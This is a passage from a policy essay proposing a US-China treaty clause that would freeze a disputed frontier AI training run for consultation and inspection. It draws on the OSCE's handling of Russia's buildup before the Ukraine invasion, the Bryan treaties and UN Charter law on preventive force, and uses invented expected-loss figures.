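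Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had used the same procedure to ask Belarus about its joint exercise with Russia. Belarus did attend the meeting, but the EU complained that it did not give adequate information about the size and scope of the exercise. Ten days later, Russian troops who had entered Belarus for the exercise were advancing on Kyiv.

### Whether the refusal was a useful warning

The American delegation said Russia's refusal "reinforces our grave concerns". Satellites and intelligence agencies had followed the buildup for months, so the delegation already had those concerns. Russia often refused such requests, so this refusal added less to them than it might seem. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request* (2022) reports that Moscow also declined to explain itself in 2014, the year it seized Crimea. In April 2021 Russia again stayed away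 from talks about a buildup near Ukraine, and no invasion followed that spring.

Suppose an observer thought the chance of a Russian invasion was 50 percent, and that Russia would refuse to explain itself 95 percent of the time if it planned to invade and 60 percent of the time if it was bluffing. A refusal would then raise the chance of invasion only to about 61 percent, while a full answer, with a visit to the troops, would lower it to about 11 percent. On these invented figures, the procedure could reassure observers more than it could alarm them, but Russia did not give the answer that would have reassured them.

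The refusal was still politically useful, because it left Russia without an innocent explanation on the record and gave 44 governments a shared account of who had been willing to talk. That may have made it easier to agree on sanctions, though the invasion was a much stronger reason for them.

Russia owed an explanation and was also preparing to attack, so its silence was a warning to Ukraine to prepare to defend itself. In a dispute over an AI training run, the builder would owe the explanation and the objector might attack. If the builder refused to explain, the objector would have another reason to strike.

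A refusal might also mean little, since companies with harmless projects have trade secrets to protect. If refusing brought an agreed penalty, most harmless builders would presumably cooperate. If only 10 percent of them still refused, a refusal would raise the objector's suspicion that a project is dangerous from 50 percent to about 90 percent. Penalties therefore make a refusal more informative but also more likely to provoke an attack, so the clause has to give the objector another way to respond.

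### What a government gives up by talking

A government that objects to a training run alerts the builder that an attack may follow. The builder can then move copies of the model, strengthen its defenses or hurry to finish. But talks may also settle the matter, either because the project proves harmless or because the builder changes it. Other governments are also more likely to support a state that tried to negotiate first, and to punish one that broke a promise to do so.

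In an invented example, a government sees a 60 percent chance that a run is dangerous. As in the earlier strike example, it would lose 100 if a dangerous project succeeded and 30 from any strike. A surprise attack has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. If the government attacks at once, its expected loss is therefore 42, which is the 30 from striking plus 12 for the chance that the run is dangerous and the attack fails (0.6 × 0.2 × 100).

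If the government talks first and the builder uses the time, the chance that a strike stops the project falls to 50 percent. If the talks fail, the government expects to lose 60 whether or not it strikes. The table shows how likely a settlement must be for talking to be the better choice, assuming a settlement leaves the government with no loss.

| What the clause provides | Expected loss from attacking at once | Expected loss if talks fail | Chance of settlement needed |
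|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to talk | 42 | 60 | Above 30% |
| The same promise, with a penalty of 15 for breaking it | 57 | 60 | Above 5% |
| A freeze that partly works (a later strike succeeds 70% of the time) | 42 | 48 | Above 12.5% |
| A complete freeze | 42 | 42 | Any chance at all |

With a complete freeze, the objector loses nothing by waiting, so even talks that are unlikely to succeed are worth holding. In the table, the penalty works almost as well, but it depends on whether the attacker is caught and whether other states are willing to act. Italy probably expected the League's sanctions to be weak, as they turned out to be.

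A penalty for breaching the duty to consult has no effect on sabotage that nobody can trace, even if the agreement forbids covert attacks. A government could lodge a formal objection, attend the talks and have its hackers damage the data center in the same week. It could also skip the objection, since objecting would make it a suspect if the project later failed.

A freeze helps slightly here because a saboteur can do less damage to a paused run, especially if the builder keeps a saved copy offline. An intruder could still plant malware that activates when training restarts, so engineers would need time to check the system before resuming.

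### A clause with a freeze

Suppose the United States and China agreed to the following terms. Either government may object to a training run by the other, whether announced or discovered. The builder must pause the run within 24 hours and admit inspectors the same day. The two governments then talk for up to 30 days, during which the objector may not attack the project by any means, including cyber sabotage. After 30 days the freeze ends unless both agree to extend it.

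The freeze would have to stop the chips doing the training and also bar the builder from continuing the run at another site, training the saved model further or setting AI agents to improve it. Researchers could still think about better methods, and copies of the model could leave the building unnoticed, so negotiators should expect something like the third row of the table.

It is easier to verify that a training run has paused than to verify its purpose. If the chips are idle, the site's power use falls and stays low, and inspectors can confirm this without seeing the model or its code. The builder will want to use the idle chips to serve customers, which would save money but make cheating much easier. One compromise is to allow only work that inspectors can spot-check.

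The inspectors must be ready before any dispute begins. Bryan's treaty allowed six months to appoint the commission, which was tolerable in 1914. For AI, the two governments would have to approve the inspectors' names, visas and instruments in advance, and station them within a few hours of the declared sites. If inspections start on day 20 of a 30-day freeze, the governments have little time to discuss the findings.

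The end date must also be fixed in advance, and the period should start with the objection. The Bryan and League periods both depended on a commission or committee doing its work first, so a slow or obstructive party could stretch them. Extending the deadline by agreement would do no harm, but a government that could extend it alone could turn a temporary freeze into a ban, which the builder would never accept. The safe length of the period depends on how much usable time a rival has, and a freeze adds to that time because the run makes no progress during the talks.

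Negotiators should also settle beforehand what happens if someone refuses. At the OSCE, Russia could reject the procedure, skip the meetings and oppose any decision without an automatic penalty. The League did impose penalties, but only after its members had argued about what they should be. Washington and Beijing could instead list measures that each may take without a vote. If China refused a freeze, the United States might suspend sales of AI chips, and if the United States refused, China might suspend exports of rare-earth metals. Both have used trade this way before, so the threats would be believable, though they would be weaker if the two were already in a trade war.

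Releasing the objector from its promise not to attack as soon as the builder refuses would turn a dispute about access into a countdown to a possible attack. It is still the most tempting penalty, and at least a realistic one, because few governments would feel bound to wait while a run continued. Waiting another week or so, while the trade measures take effect and the leaders speak directly, would give a builder that had refused out of pride or confusion a chance to change its mind.

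### Objections made in bad faith

A right to pause a rival's work invites abuse. A 30-day pause makes a 100-day training run 30% longer. If a developer trains three such models in sequence and a rival objects to each, the developer loses 90 days, enough for a rival three months behind to catch up. The rival would not have to lie, because almost any frontier model has abilities that a foreign government could honestly call worrying.

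Making the objector pay for a groundless complaint would not deter a superpower. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, leaving 100,000 of them idle for 30 days costs $144 million. Paying that amount would compensate the company for its idle chips, but it would be cheap for a government that wanted to slow a rival.

A better test is to make the objector pause its own largest run for the same period, as Bryan's early treaties froze both sides' armaments. Suppose each 30-day pause sets the pausing state back by 10 and benefits its rival by 10. The two pauses then cancel out, so an objector that only wants to gain ground gains nothing. The worried government in the earlier example expected to lose at least 42, so it would gladly give up 10 for a real chance of a settlement. Unlike words alone, its willingness to stop its own work would also be evidence that its fear was sincere.

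This works only if both countries have something comparable to pause. A state whose best model is already finished, or whose companies have no large training run under way, gives up very little. Companies in other countries would also gain ground on both countries during the pause. Bryan's early treaties made an exception for a similar danger from third powers, but such an exception would be easy to exploit here, since a builder could always claim that a competitor was close behind.

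Limiting each country to one freeze a year would also reduce abuse, but a builder could provoke its rival into objecting to a harmless run that looked suspicious, then start the run that mattered. A shorter automatic pause may be safer. Any objection would stop a run for five days, long enough for an explanation and a first inspection. The freeze would continue to 30 days only if the inspectors' measurements did not match the builder's notice, for example because the site had done far more computing than declared. Three unfounded objections in a year would then delay the builder by 15 days.

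Nobody would have to vote on that test, so neither government could block it. But it only detects false declarations, and a builder could accurately declare a dangerous run. Negotiators would need a second test to cover that case, based on what the half-trained model can do, such as carrying out AI research without supervision. Scientists do not yet have a measure of this that both rivals would trust, and until they do, a seriously worried government would be reluctant to give up its right to a full freeze. The builder will also want a narrower test than the objector.

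### What the law allows when the talks end

Article 33 of the UN Charter already requires member states in a dispute likely to endanger international peace to first seek a solution by negotiation, inquiry or other peaceful means, although it sets no timetable. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and, under Article 51, self-defense "if an armed attack occurs".

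Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. The classic formula, from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, requires a danger that leaves "no moment for deliberation". A preventive strike on a training run would not meet that standard, because no attack is imminent. Some governments, including the United States in its 2002 security strategy, have claimed a wider right, but most states reject it. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

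The law on cyber sabotage is less settled. Governments widely accept that a hack can count as force if it causes damage comparable to a bombing, for example by destroying a site's cooling system, but they disagree about whether a hack that only corrupts a model counts.

Washington and Beijing can each veto a Security Council resolution against itself, so neither could get the Council's approval to strike the other. The two governments also cannot write a general license for preventive strikes into a treaty, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. Bryan's treaty restored each side's freedom to act after the report, at a time when international law still allowed states to go to war. A modern clause that copied his wording might seem to permit an attack on day 31. Its drafters should state that neither government gains any new right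 to use force when the talks expire.
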